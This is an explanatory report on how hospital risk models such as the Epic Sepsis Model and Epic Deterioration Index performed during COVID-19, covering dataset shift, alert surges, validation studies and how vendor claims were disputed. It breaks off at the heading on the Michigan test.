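# Hospital risk models in the COVID-19 pandemic: what failed, who noticed, and lessons for oversight

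## How hospital risk models work and what the pandemic changed

A hospital risk model is a formula or machine-learning program that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate the chance of a bad outcome, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), transfer to intensive care or death. A nurse can work out some scores by hand. Other models use dozens of measurements and run inside the electronic health record, the hospital's database of vital signs, test results, diagnoses and orders. Hospitals use risk models because doctors and nurses look after many patients at once and can miss early signs that one is getting worse. Within a few weeks in early 2020, COVID-19 changed who those patients were, what staff recorded about them and how staff treated them, while the models kept producing scores based on data from earlier patients.

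### From record to action

A hypothetical 76-year-old woman is on a general medical ward with pneumonia. In the afternoon, a nurse measures her pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen level and adds them to her record, which already holds that morning's blood results. Nobody yet thinks she is in danger. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes what would happen next at Stanford Hospital in California.

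The Epic Deterioration Index estimates the risk that a hospital patient will be transferred to intensive care, have a cardiac arrest, need an emergency call to the hospital's rapid response team, or die. It is made by Epic Systems, the leading supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals. Every 15 minutes, a program takes the latest values of 31 measures from the patient's record and feeds them into a logistic regression, a formula that weights each input, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk. The patient's score can range from 0 to 100.

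Stanford set its alert threshold at a score of 65, and staff see nothing below that. When the woman's score crosses it, a flag appears beside her name in the patient list, a banner appears in her chart, and a message goes to a mobile device. The banner shows a 1 in 5 chance that she will need the rapid response team or intensive care within the next 6 to 18 hours. It doesn't show her score, because the designers thought the model ranked patients too poorly for staff to treat an 80 as worse than a 70.

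After the alert, a nurse or doctor goes to see the patient and judges whether it makes sense. The team then meets briefly to go through a checklist covering why she might be deteriorating, her oxygen needs, what to change in her care, and what to do if she gets worse. They don't have to change her treatment, and a clinician who finds her well can act against the model's output, which is called an override.

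Whether these models help patients depends on the alerts and the staff response as well as the scores. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, compared Stanford patients whose highest score fell just short of 65 with patients who just reached it. Emergency calls, cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care were 10.4 percentage points less common among those who reached it, though the plausible range was 0.8 to 20.1 points and there was no clear difference in deaths. The estimate covers the combined effect of the model, the alert and the team meeting, so the improvement can't be attributed to the score alone.

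Stanford bought its model and tested it on its own patients, but other hospitals build theirs. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model that a Duke University Hospital team developed from 42,000 inpatient stays. It pulls new data every hour and estimates the chance of sepsis in the next four hours. Many hospitals use both bought and in-house models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, roughly two-thirds of which used predictive models. Of those, 74% had models from their health record supplier, 68% had models from another company and 55% had models they developed themselves, though that last category probably includes adapted commercial products.

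A hospital may have limited power to fix a purchased model that goes wrong. It can usually change the model's threshold or switch off its alerts, but Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) point out in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that the license may forbid it to refit the formula. Hospitals are also responsible for checking their models, but they do so unevenly. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report results from the 2024 round of the same national survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Among hospitals with predictive models, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some of them after installation, and 58% said they did so for most or all. These figures are self-reported. The 2023 round did not include the question, so the survey gives no baseline for the pandemic years.

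### How to measure a model's performance

Once a hospital has set a threshold, three proportions describe how well the flags match what later happens. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) stress that sensitivity and specificity start from the outcome, whereas PPV starts from the alert. A nurse at the bedside knows whether the model has flagged a patient but not whether the outcome will occur.

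PPV also depends on prevalence, meaning how common the outcome is among the patients the model scores:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The top line is the share of all patients who are both flagged and truly heading for the outcome. The bottom line adds the false alarms. Take a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and run it on 1,000 patients at two different prevalences:

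| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 100 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 40 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 10 |
| False flags | 90 | 95 |
| All flags | 170 | 135 |
| PPV | about 47% | about 30% |

The model has not changed and still catches four out of five patients with the outcome, but the share of its alerts that are correct has fallen from nearly half to less than a third.

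Real prevalences are often lower still. In the Stanford validation, 152 of 6,232 hospital stays (2.44%) included one of the events the team was trying to predict. At the threshold of 65, sensitivity and PPV were both 20%, so the model caught about 30 events, missed about 120 and produced about 120 false alarms. Its specificity must still have been close to 98%.

A hospital can lower the risk threshold to catch more patients, but this also causes more false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues argue that hospitals should choose the threshold on medical grounds, because acting at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one.

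Two further measures need no threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the model ranks patients. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. When a well-calibrated model assigns patients a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 of them have the outcome. A crude check is to divide the number of outcomes that occurred by the number the model predicted; a ratio above 1 means the model underestimated the risk.

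### Three kinds of dataset shift

All these figures describe how a model performs on one set of patients. Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) sorts it into three basic kinds, using X for the inputs and Y for the outcome.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of a model's inputs. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* notes that if a hospital revises its screening routine and orders a certain blood test less often, a model that relies on that test receives fewer results. The inputs can shift in this way even if the patients are no different.

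Prevalence shift, usually called "prior probability shift" in the technical literature, is a change in how common the outcome is, or P(Y). *Hospitalizations and Mortality From Non–SARS-CoV-2 Causes* (Dang, Thakker and colleagues, 2022) gives a national example from Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65. Among Medicare patients admitted for common medical conditions other than COVID-19, 9.4% died within 30 days in 2019 and 11.5% in the year from April 2020.

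Concept shift is a change in P(Y given X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example. Before 2020, a fever in a hospital patient was fairly often a sign of bacterial sepsis. Once many patients had fevers from COVID-19, the same temperature was weaker evidence of sepsis, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis model that was sending spurious alerts.

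The definitions are not quite settled. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) uses the term covariate shift only if P(Y given X) stays fixed, and prevalence shift only if patients with the outcome look the same as before, as do those without it. These strict definitions are useful because they have known consequences. Under strict prevalence shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, as in the table above, and a simple adjustment to the predicted risks repairs the model. Wan and colleagues drop the conditions because, they argue, real shifts occur together. Their example is a model for deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein, which researchers built on patients in specialist care and then tried in primary care. The condition was rarer there, and sensitivity and specificity fell as well. The looser usage fits the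 events of 2020 better.

The three kinds of change also differ in how soon a hospital can detect them. It can spot a change in inputs the same day by counting them. It can see a change in prevalence only once outcomes are known, and a change in how inputs relate to outcomes only once it has both for enough patients to compare the new relationship with the old.

### What changed in spring 2020

Hospitals cut back surgery first, after the American College of Surgeons and federal officials urged them in mid-March 2020 to postpone operations that could wait. Mattingly, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in US Surgical Procedures and Health Care System Response*, found 48% fewer procedures between March 15 and early May than in the same weeks of 2019. Cataract operations fell by almost 90%, while cesarean deliveries held steady. Patients having planned operations are mostly at low risk of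 dying in hospital, so their absence alone would have raised the average risk of the remaining patients.

Other patients stayed away too. Dang and colleagues counted 43% fewer non-COVID medical admissions in April 2020 than a year earlier, and the 30-day death rate among those admitted peaked at 13.5%, compared with monthly rates of 8.9% to 10.2% in 2019. The inpatients were sicker, but that may not fully explain the increase. After adjustment for age, diagnosis, other illnesses and type of hospital, the odds of death over the first pandemic year were still 20% higher than in 2019. Patients with similar records were dying more often than before, which is concept shift, whether the cause was later arrival, strained care or a severity that billing records do not capture. However, *Emergency medical admissions and COVID-19* found that non-COVID emergency admissions rose in 2020 at the single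 hospital it studied.

The disease itself also brought fever and low oxygen to the wards on a scale that no model's training data contained. *Effects of the COVID-19 Epidemic on Hospital Admissions for Non-Communicable Diseases* reports that COVID-19 accounted for 52% of admissions at a large Italian hospital between late February and mid-May.

Outpatient clinics moved appointments to telephone and video. Patients seen remotely did not have blood drawn at the visit, so routine test results went missing from their records. This is probably why a cancer mortality model at the University of Pennsylvania began to miss high-risk patients.

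Treatment also changed from month to month. At the Italian hospital, the death rate was 27.4% up to the end of March and 9.6% afterward. The single-hospital study of emergency admissions found that COVID-19 mortality fell by 36% later in 2020. Its authors suggest growing experience and the adoption of glucocorticoids, a class of anti-inflammatory steroid, as reasons. Refitting a model was therefore not a simple fix, because a model refitted to March's patients would have overestimated the risk by the autumn.

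### What counts as failure

Staff on a ward are most likely to notice too many alerts. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom*, an article for nurse leaders, describes how nurses tire of sepsis alerts that interrupt them about patients who plainly do not have sepsis. Alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after too many false or useless ones, can set in even when the model works exactly as before. Davis and colleagues followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee that estimates the risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year, the model flagged a median of 19 patients for each true case. In February 2021 the hospital began applying it to a much broader group of patients, and the figure rose to 136, although it was only 22 among the kind of patients the model had originally covered.

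Patients the model misses are harder to notice because they trigger no alert. A model can also flag roughly the right people but give them the wrong probabilities, which matters wherever staff read the number. Stanford's "1 in 5" figure came from patients admitted between January and May 2020, both before and after the virus arrived, and it might not have held a year later.

A statistically sound alert may still come too late to be useful. The Stanford team wanted at least six hours' warning, since less would leave too little time to act. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison of six scores across 362,926 patient encounters, found that the Epic Deterioration Index's high-risk alert came a median of one hour before the event. The median for NEWS, a score that needs no computer, was eight hours.

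These failures can occur separately, and no single measure detects all of them. Van Calster and colleagues show this for AUROC with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is cancerous. Dividing all its predictions by 100 would leave the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but no woman's predicted risk would then be high enough to prompt major surgery. The model's actual predictions had an excellent AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women, yet there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted.

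PPV can also mislead by rising when a model gets worse at detecting cases. Suppose that in the worked example prevalence doubles from 10% to 20% while sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%. PPV rises from 47% to 60%, so the alerts look more trustworthy, but the model now misses 80 patients in every 1,000, up from 20.

A successful alert can also be recorded as a false alarm, if it leads a team to prevent the event it predicted. Davis and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in a model of hospital readmissions, where fewer readmissions than predicted could mean that care has improved or that the model is going out of date. They recommend choosing a measure that fits how the model is used, which means the number of patients flagged per true case when a clinic is deciding whether it can afford to screen, and calibration when clinicians act on a patient's individual risk.

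## The Epic sepsis model: a surge of alerts and a pause in Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital stopped sending staff alerts from a widely used sepsis model because nurses were receiving too many. The episode has become a standard example of dataset shift. There is solid evidence that alerts surged in Michigan and elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that the model became less accurate. The model had not been very accurate to begin with.

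### How the model works

Epic Systems makes both the Epic Sepsis Model and the deterioration index that Stanford uses. Epic built the sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a penalized logistic regression, which keeps its weights small to avoid fitting the quirks of its training data. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists its inputs as demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures.

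The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan physician who heads the hospital committee that oversees such models, explains in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percent chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8 and that a committee at Michigan chose 6. Sepsis is uncommon, so a low threshold is not surprising. Taken at face value, a score of 6 means that about 16 out of 17 patients with that score will not develop sepsis in the next six hours.

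The model spread quickly because it came with the health record software that many hospitals already had. Epic said that 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it in 2021, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

### Its record before the pandemic

The model looked fairly good in an early test by Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic. On 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals in 2017, its AUROC was 0.73, against 0.62 for the warning score the hospitals already used. However, patients reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after their first lactate test. Doctors often order this blood test when they suspect sepsis, so staff probably already suspected it in many of the patients the model flagged.

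The test that made the model notorious, published by Singh and his colleagues in June 2021, covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. At the threshold of 6, the model alerted on 18% of all stays, roughly 7,000, and 843 of those patients had or went on to develop sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 cases, about two thirds of the total. The PPV was 12%, so staff would have had to check eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

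The model was supposed to catch sepsis cases that doctors would otherwise overlook, but it did little to help. Only 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis it caught had not received antibiotics promptly, about one in 38 of all the patients it flagged. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients with sepsis the model missed.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the threshold was too low for ordinary ward staff and suited a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net". It also said that hospitals must tune the model before using it, and that those 183 patients were people who "otherwise might have been missed". A spokesperson pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where use of the model was associated with a 4% reduction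 in deaths among sepsis patients.

The complaint about the threshold is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of sepsis cases and would have missed more. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUROC, and Michigan's was within the range Epic suggested.

A better explanation for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures is that the two sides were predicting different things. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. His team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not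 the one that matters to patients.

Kamran and colleagues later showed how much the timing matters. They scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, each time leaving out more of the later predictions. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
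|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. The model looked accurate only when it could use data from after the doctors had acted, and its inputs included antibiotics. Part of the drop occurred because a patient's record contains less information early in a stay. The AUROC of a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. But the Epic model's fell further, which suggests that it relied more on what doctors were already doing.

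### Spring 2020 at Michigan

Michigan's nurses were receiving alerts from this model when COVID-19 arrived. The hospital had postponed planned surgery, and the patients who remained were often very ill. Nurses began to report that sepsis alerts had risen to levels that, in Singh's words, "felt untenable".

Singh's committee then paused the alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) dates the decision to April 2020, between three and four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission. The program still calculated scores in the background, so Kamran and colleagues could later use scores from the rest of the year.

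The nurses' reports are the only evidence of how the surge felt on the wards. Neither Wong and colleagues nor the university's account gives the number of complaints or of alerts that nurses ignored. Singh says the study did not quantify alert fatigue. He also co-wrote the 2018–2019 validation, the alert study and *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the 2021 letter that made the case famous. He was unusually well placed to know what happened, but these publications are not independent evidence of it.

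### The count at 24 hospitals

Wong and colleagues examined whether the alerts had really increased and whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. They collected the model's scores from November 3, 2019, to April 25, 2020, at 24 hospitals in four health systems: the University of Michigan, NYU Langone Health in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St. Louis. They aligned the hospitals by the date of each one's first COVID-19 case and applied the same rule to all of them, counting an alert when a patient's score was 6 or higher, with at most one alert per patient per day. The figures below therefore show how many alerts this rule would have produced, which may differ from the number nurses received.

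| Week starting, in days from first COVID-19 case | Alerts per day | Patients in hospital | Share of patients alerting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −56 | 881 | 10,302 | 8.6% |
| −49 | 863 | 10,105 | 8.5% |
| −42 | 899 | 10,183 | 8.8% |
| −35 | 936 | 10,364 | 9.0% |
| −28 | 983 | 10,245 | 9.6% |
| −21 | 953 | 10,159 | 9.4% |
| −14 | 956 | 10,001 | 9.6% |
| −7 | 894 | 10,189 | 8.8% |
| 0 | 921 | 9,830 | 9.4% |
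| 7 | 911 | 8,593 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 1,042 | 6,861 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 1,363 | 6,634 | 20.5% |
| 28 | 1,478 | 6,475 | 22.8% |
| 35 | 1,504 | 6,536 | 23.0% |

The study's main comparison is between the week that began 21 days before the first case and the week that began 21 days after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with alerts rose from 9% to 21%, so a nurse with the same number of patients as before would have had more than twice as many alerts. Alerts kept rising for another two weeks, to 58% above the earlier level. The weeks before the first case had been so steady that even a simple control chart, which marks the limits of normal variation, would have shown the change.

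The increase was not uniform. Alerting generally rose at the larger hospitals, while the smaller ones varied more. Michigan's pause coincided with the rise.

Some of the increase in the share came from emptier wards. When patients without alerts go home, alerting patients make up a larger part of those who remain, even if the model scores everyone as before. The table gives a rough upper limit for this effect. If only patients without alerts had left, the 953 alerting patients would have made up about 14% of the remaining 6,634. The actual share was 21%, so emptier wards can account for at most 5 of the 11 percentage points of the rise. The true contribution was probably smaller, because some of the patients who left would have triggered alerts too.

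The timing fits this split. In the week beginning seven days after the first case, the share rose to 11% while the number of alerts stayed flat, as expected if hospitals were simply emptying. The number of alerts then rose, and by the week beginning on day 21 there were 410 more a day than before. Departures could not have produced these extra alerts. They had to come from patients who scored higher than the ones they replaced, or who spent more days above the threshold.

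### Why the alerts increased

The 2021 letter describes a concept shift in which fever became weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis. This is the usual explanation for the extra alerts, and if it is right, many of them would have been wrong. The explanation is plausible, but the letter contains no data on fever, sepsis or the accuracy of the alerts. It also cites changes in patients' demographic characteristics as a cause. Such changes are covariate shift, which need not alter how strongly fever indicates bacterial sepsis.

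Wong and colleagues were more cautious four months later, although Singh was an author of both publications. They wrote that dataset shift "could have" caused the increase, and they listed as a limitation that they had not checked the model's accuracy. They also offered a simpler explanation, that the remaining patients were sicker. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave were transferred to intensive care or died. A model designed to flag signs of serious illness should produce more alerts when a larger share of patients are seriously ill, even if it works as well as before.

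Pre-pandemic figures from Michigan suggest that an increase in sepsis alone would not explain the surge in alerts. With a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and sepsis in 7% of stays, the model flags 18% of patients. If sepsis had doubled to 14% of stays and nothing else had changed, it would have flagged 19%. Even with sepsis in half of all stays, it would have flagged only 25%. The comparison is rough because these are rates per stay at one hospital, while the table counts alerts per day at 24 hospitals. But the share of patients with alerts more than doubled, and higher prevalence alone could hardly have caused that. Patients with sepsis, patients without it, or both must have been scoring higher than before.

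Higher scores among patients without sepsis mean lower specificity, but the model may not have become less accurate for any individual patient. A healthy person recovering from a knee operation is easy to identify as not having sepsis. When hospitals postponed such operations, they removed the easiest cases, which would have lowered specificity even if every remaining patient had kept the same score.

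The available evidence suggests that the model did not become worse at telling which COVID-19 patients had sepsis, which weakens the fever explanation. Kamran and colleagues cite a 2023 study of nine hospitals in which the model's discrimination (its ability to rank patients by risk) was similar in patients with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. In their own Michigan data, the AUROC for the period up to the end of 2020 was 0.62, almost the same as the 0.63 an earlier Michigan team found for the period before the pandemic. However, the two teams defined sepsis slightly differently, and most of the later team's 27 months came before the virus, so the average could hide a few weeks of poor performance in spring 2020.

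A steady AUROC also does not rule out the fever explanation. If the virus raised the scores of all COVID-19 patients by a similar amount, their ranking would stay the same while far more of them crossed the threshold. The predicted risks would then be too high, and a smaller share of alerts would be correct. Settling the matter would require comparing the PPV or the calibration of the scores before and after the virus arrived, which Wong and colleagues did not do.

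Any antibiotics that doctors gave COVID-19 patients as a precaution could also have raised their sepsis scores, because the model used antibiotics as an input. None of these studies tested this.

It is also unclear what would have counted as a false alert. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* notes that viruses such as the one that causes COVID-19 can lead to sepsis. An alert for a patient whose organs were failing because of the virus might therefore have been correct. It could still have been unhelpful, because hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Wong and colleagues also say that even accurate alerts might not have suited the circumstances.

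The committee's decision to pause the alerts was reasonable under any of these explanations, because the alerts weren't helping, whether or not they had become less accurate. Nurses had more alerts than they could handle, the standard response did not fit many of the patients, and the model had shown little ability to find cases before doctors did.

### What later accounts got wrong

The poor results that people usually have in mind come from the Michigan validation, whose last patients entered the hospital in October 2019, before the pandemic. Those results can't show that COVID-19 made the Epic model less accurate, yet many retellings treat the surge in alerts as a measured loss of accuracy. According to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens*, COVID-19 changed the demographics of patients and made the tool "ineffective". The confusion is understandable because the validation came out in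 June 2021, more than a year into the pandemic, and the letter about the pause followed in July.

Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) makes a related mistake. It attributes a drop in a sepsis algorithm's performance, found by the health news outlet STAT, to changes in patients during the pandemic. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), the technical supplement to STAT's investigation, trained imitations of commercial sepsis models on MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of patient records, and tracked their performance over time. It did not test Epic's model in a working hospital. The AUROC of one imitation, a neural network that used Epic's inputs, fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. Because this drift took place over ten years, it can't be attributed to a virus that arrived in 2020.

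The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) misreported the validation's basic figure in its summary, *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, which describes the model as "63% effective" at detecting sepsis early. But 0.63 was the AUROC, which measures only how well the model ranks patients. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases.

### What became of the model

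Michigan later turned the alerts back on, although according to the 2021 letter the committee had moved to "decommission" the model, which sounds permanent. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) states that all four health systems in the study, including Michigan, used the original model for live alerts until they switched to a new version. Michigan's data on the new version begin in November 2024. The alerts may have returned much earlier, since Singh was already describing the hospital's threshold of 6 in the present tense when the alert study appeared in November 2021. Some accounts say that Michigan retrained the original model before turning it back on, but none of the Michigan studies mentions this. Michigan did adjust the new version to its own patients.

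The original model's performance varied widely at other hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarizes the nine-hospital study that Kamran and colleagues cite, which covered more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other health problems of very sick patients. If so, the model's performance might worsen at a hospital that suddenly fills with such patients, though the study compared hospitals and did not follow any one of them through such a change.

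*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the AUROC for each of the nine hospitals, which ranged from 0.54 where 12% of patients had sepsis to 0.72 where 4% did. Combining these hospitals with the two Michigan evaluations gave a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with a plausible range of 0.61 to 0.70, well below Epic's 0.76 to 0.83. The two Michigan studies share many of the same admissions, so the pooled figure draws on less independent data than it appears to. Because the results varied so much between hospitals, it is also a poor guide to the model's performance at any single one.

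Hospitals were still installing the original model after its weaknesses became public. Harris Health, a public system in Houston, introduced it in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan validation. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to the system's two emergency departments in 2023. Within a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

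By then Epic had already released a replacement. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had started work in February 2021, before the Michigan validation appeared, and released the new version in August 2022. This version uses the international consensus definition of sepsis instead of the old one. It is also a different kind of model, made up of many decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. Hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients.

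The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and their coauthors tested it on 227,091 encounters at the four health systems and calculated the old model's scores for the same patients. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it fell only slightly when they counted only predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis. Michigan had the lowest result of the four. But false alarms remained common. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to reach that sensitivity ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a threshold that suits one hospital could be badly wrong for another.

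Even these figures may overstate how well the model works for nurses. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. When they judged each stay by its highest relevant score, as most studies do, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for each true one. But the model issues a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to respond without knowing which score will be the highest. When the researchers assessed the predictions hour by hour, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

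A common remedy, which the four-system study recommends, is to silence further alerts for several hours after the first. In the Boston data, silencing them for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53. Early false alarms were common in patients who later developed sepsis, and each one could block a later, correct alert. A hospital that silences alerts to spare its nurses may therefore miss more cases, at least if it uses a version of the model that it has not adjusted to its own patients.

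The tests of the new version all use data from patients seen in 2023 or later, so they don't show how it would have performed in the spring of 2020. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the new version for live alerts, while more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original.

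## The Epic Deterioration Index: used on COVID-19 patients before it was tested on them

In April 2020, while the University of Michigan's hospital was pausing its sepsis alerts, its clinicians were using another Epic model, the Epic Deterioration Index, to monitor COVID-19 patients. Dozens of other hospitals were doing the same, although nobody had published a peer-reviewed test of the model on any patients. Later tests found that it generally ranked COVID-19 patients about as well as it ranked other patients. However, it missed most of the COVID-19 patients who got worse, and no threshold gave it both high sensitivity and high PPV.

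### What the index predicts

Epic released the index in 2017. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, describe it as an ordinal logistic regression, a variant of logistic regression for outcomes ranked by severity. It predicts escalation of care within 12 hours (a transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response or cardiac arrest team) and death within 38 hours.

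Epic trained the index on more than 130,000 hospitalizations at three health systems between 2012 and 2016. Its inputs include age, vital signs, blood results and nurses' assessments, such as how alert the patient is and whether she needs oxygen. They do not include existing illnesses. Epic has not published the formula. In a commentary posted by Brown University (2021), physicians wrote that they could see a list of the variables and a rough estimate of each one's influence, but not the data or calculations behind the score.

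### How hospitals came to use it for COVID-19

Most of the hospitals that turned to the index already had it. Nearly 50 health systems with hundreds of hospitals were using it on general patients by the start of April 2020, according to a STAT article reposted by Awesome Capital (2020). Epic had built an update that let hospitals measure how well the index worked on COVID-19 patients, and a spokesperson said it performed well and needed no changes. Stanford decided to test it because it was already in the hospital's record system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford tests EHR tool that can predict if COVID-19 patients will need*.

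Epic promoted this use before any results were public. Its press release of April 22, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients*, quotes a doctor at a Washington health system saying the index was "helping save lives". It contains no figures on accuracy or deaths.

Two days later, STAT reported that hospitals were drawing different conclusions from small samples. Awesome Capital's *Hospitals use AI to predict Covid-19 patient decline, before knowing it works* (2020) reproduces the article. Parkview Health, which runs nine hospitals in Indiana and Ohio, looked at nearly 100 cases and found that 75% of patients who scored between 38 and 55 eventually went to intensive care. Its doctors used that range to decide whom to watch closely and whom to transfer to a larger hospital. Michigan looked at 200 patients and found the index useful only when scores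 were very high or very low. Some of its patients stayed in the middle range for days and then suddenly needed intensive care, while others with similar scores never did.

Parkview's figure is hard to interpret. The index updates every 15 minutes, and Singh told STAT that a patient's score might go from 70 to 30 to 40. Many patients on their way to intensive care would therefore pass through the middle range. The article also does not report how many patients were in that range or how often patients outside it were transferred.

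Epic (2020) said in a second press release that 21 organizations were using the index for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients by May 18. It cited a study from six health systems as evidence that the index worked. It also said that the index had shown a high risk over three hours in advance in more than 40% of cases where a patient at Parkview needed a ventilator. In well over half of such cases, then, the index could have given less than three hours' warning or none.

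According to KFF Health News' *Coronavirus Tests The Value Of Artificial Intelligence In Medicine*, Epic later said that data from the 16,000 patients at 21 organizations had validated the index. In its own release, the company had said only that those organizations were using it. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the index's use before validation "pandemic exceptionalism". Epic replied that the index was meant to support clinicians' judgment and did not replace it.

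Two large hospitals, Duke Health and UC San Francisco Health, told Reuter that they had chosen not to use risk models in their pandemic response (*In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models*). Duke's Erich Huang doubted that a model suited to one month's conditions would still suit the next month's.

### What the Michigan test found

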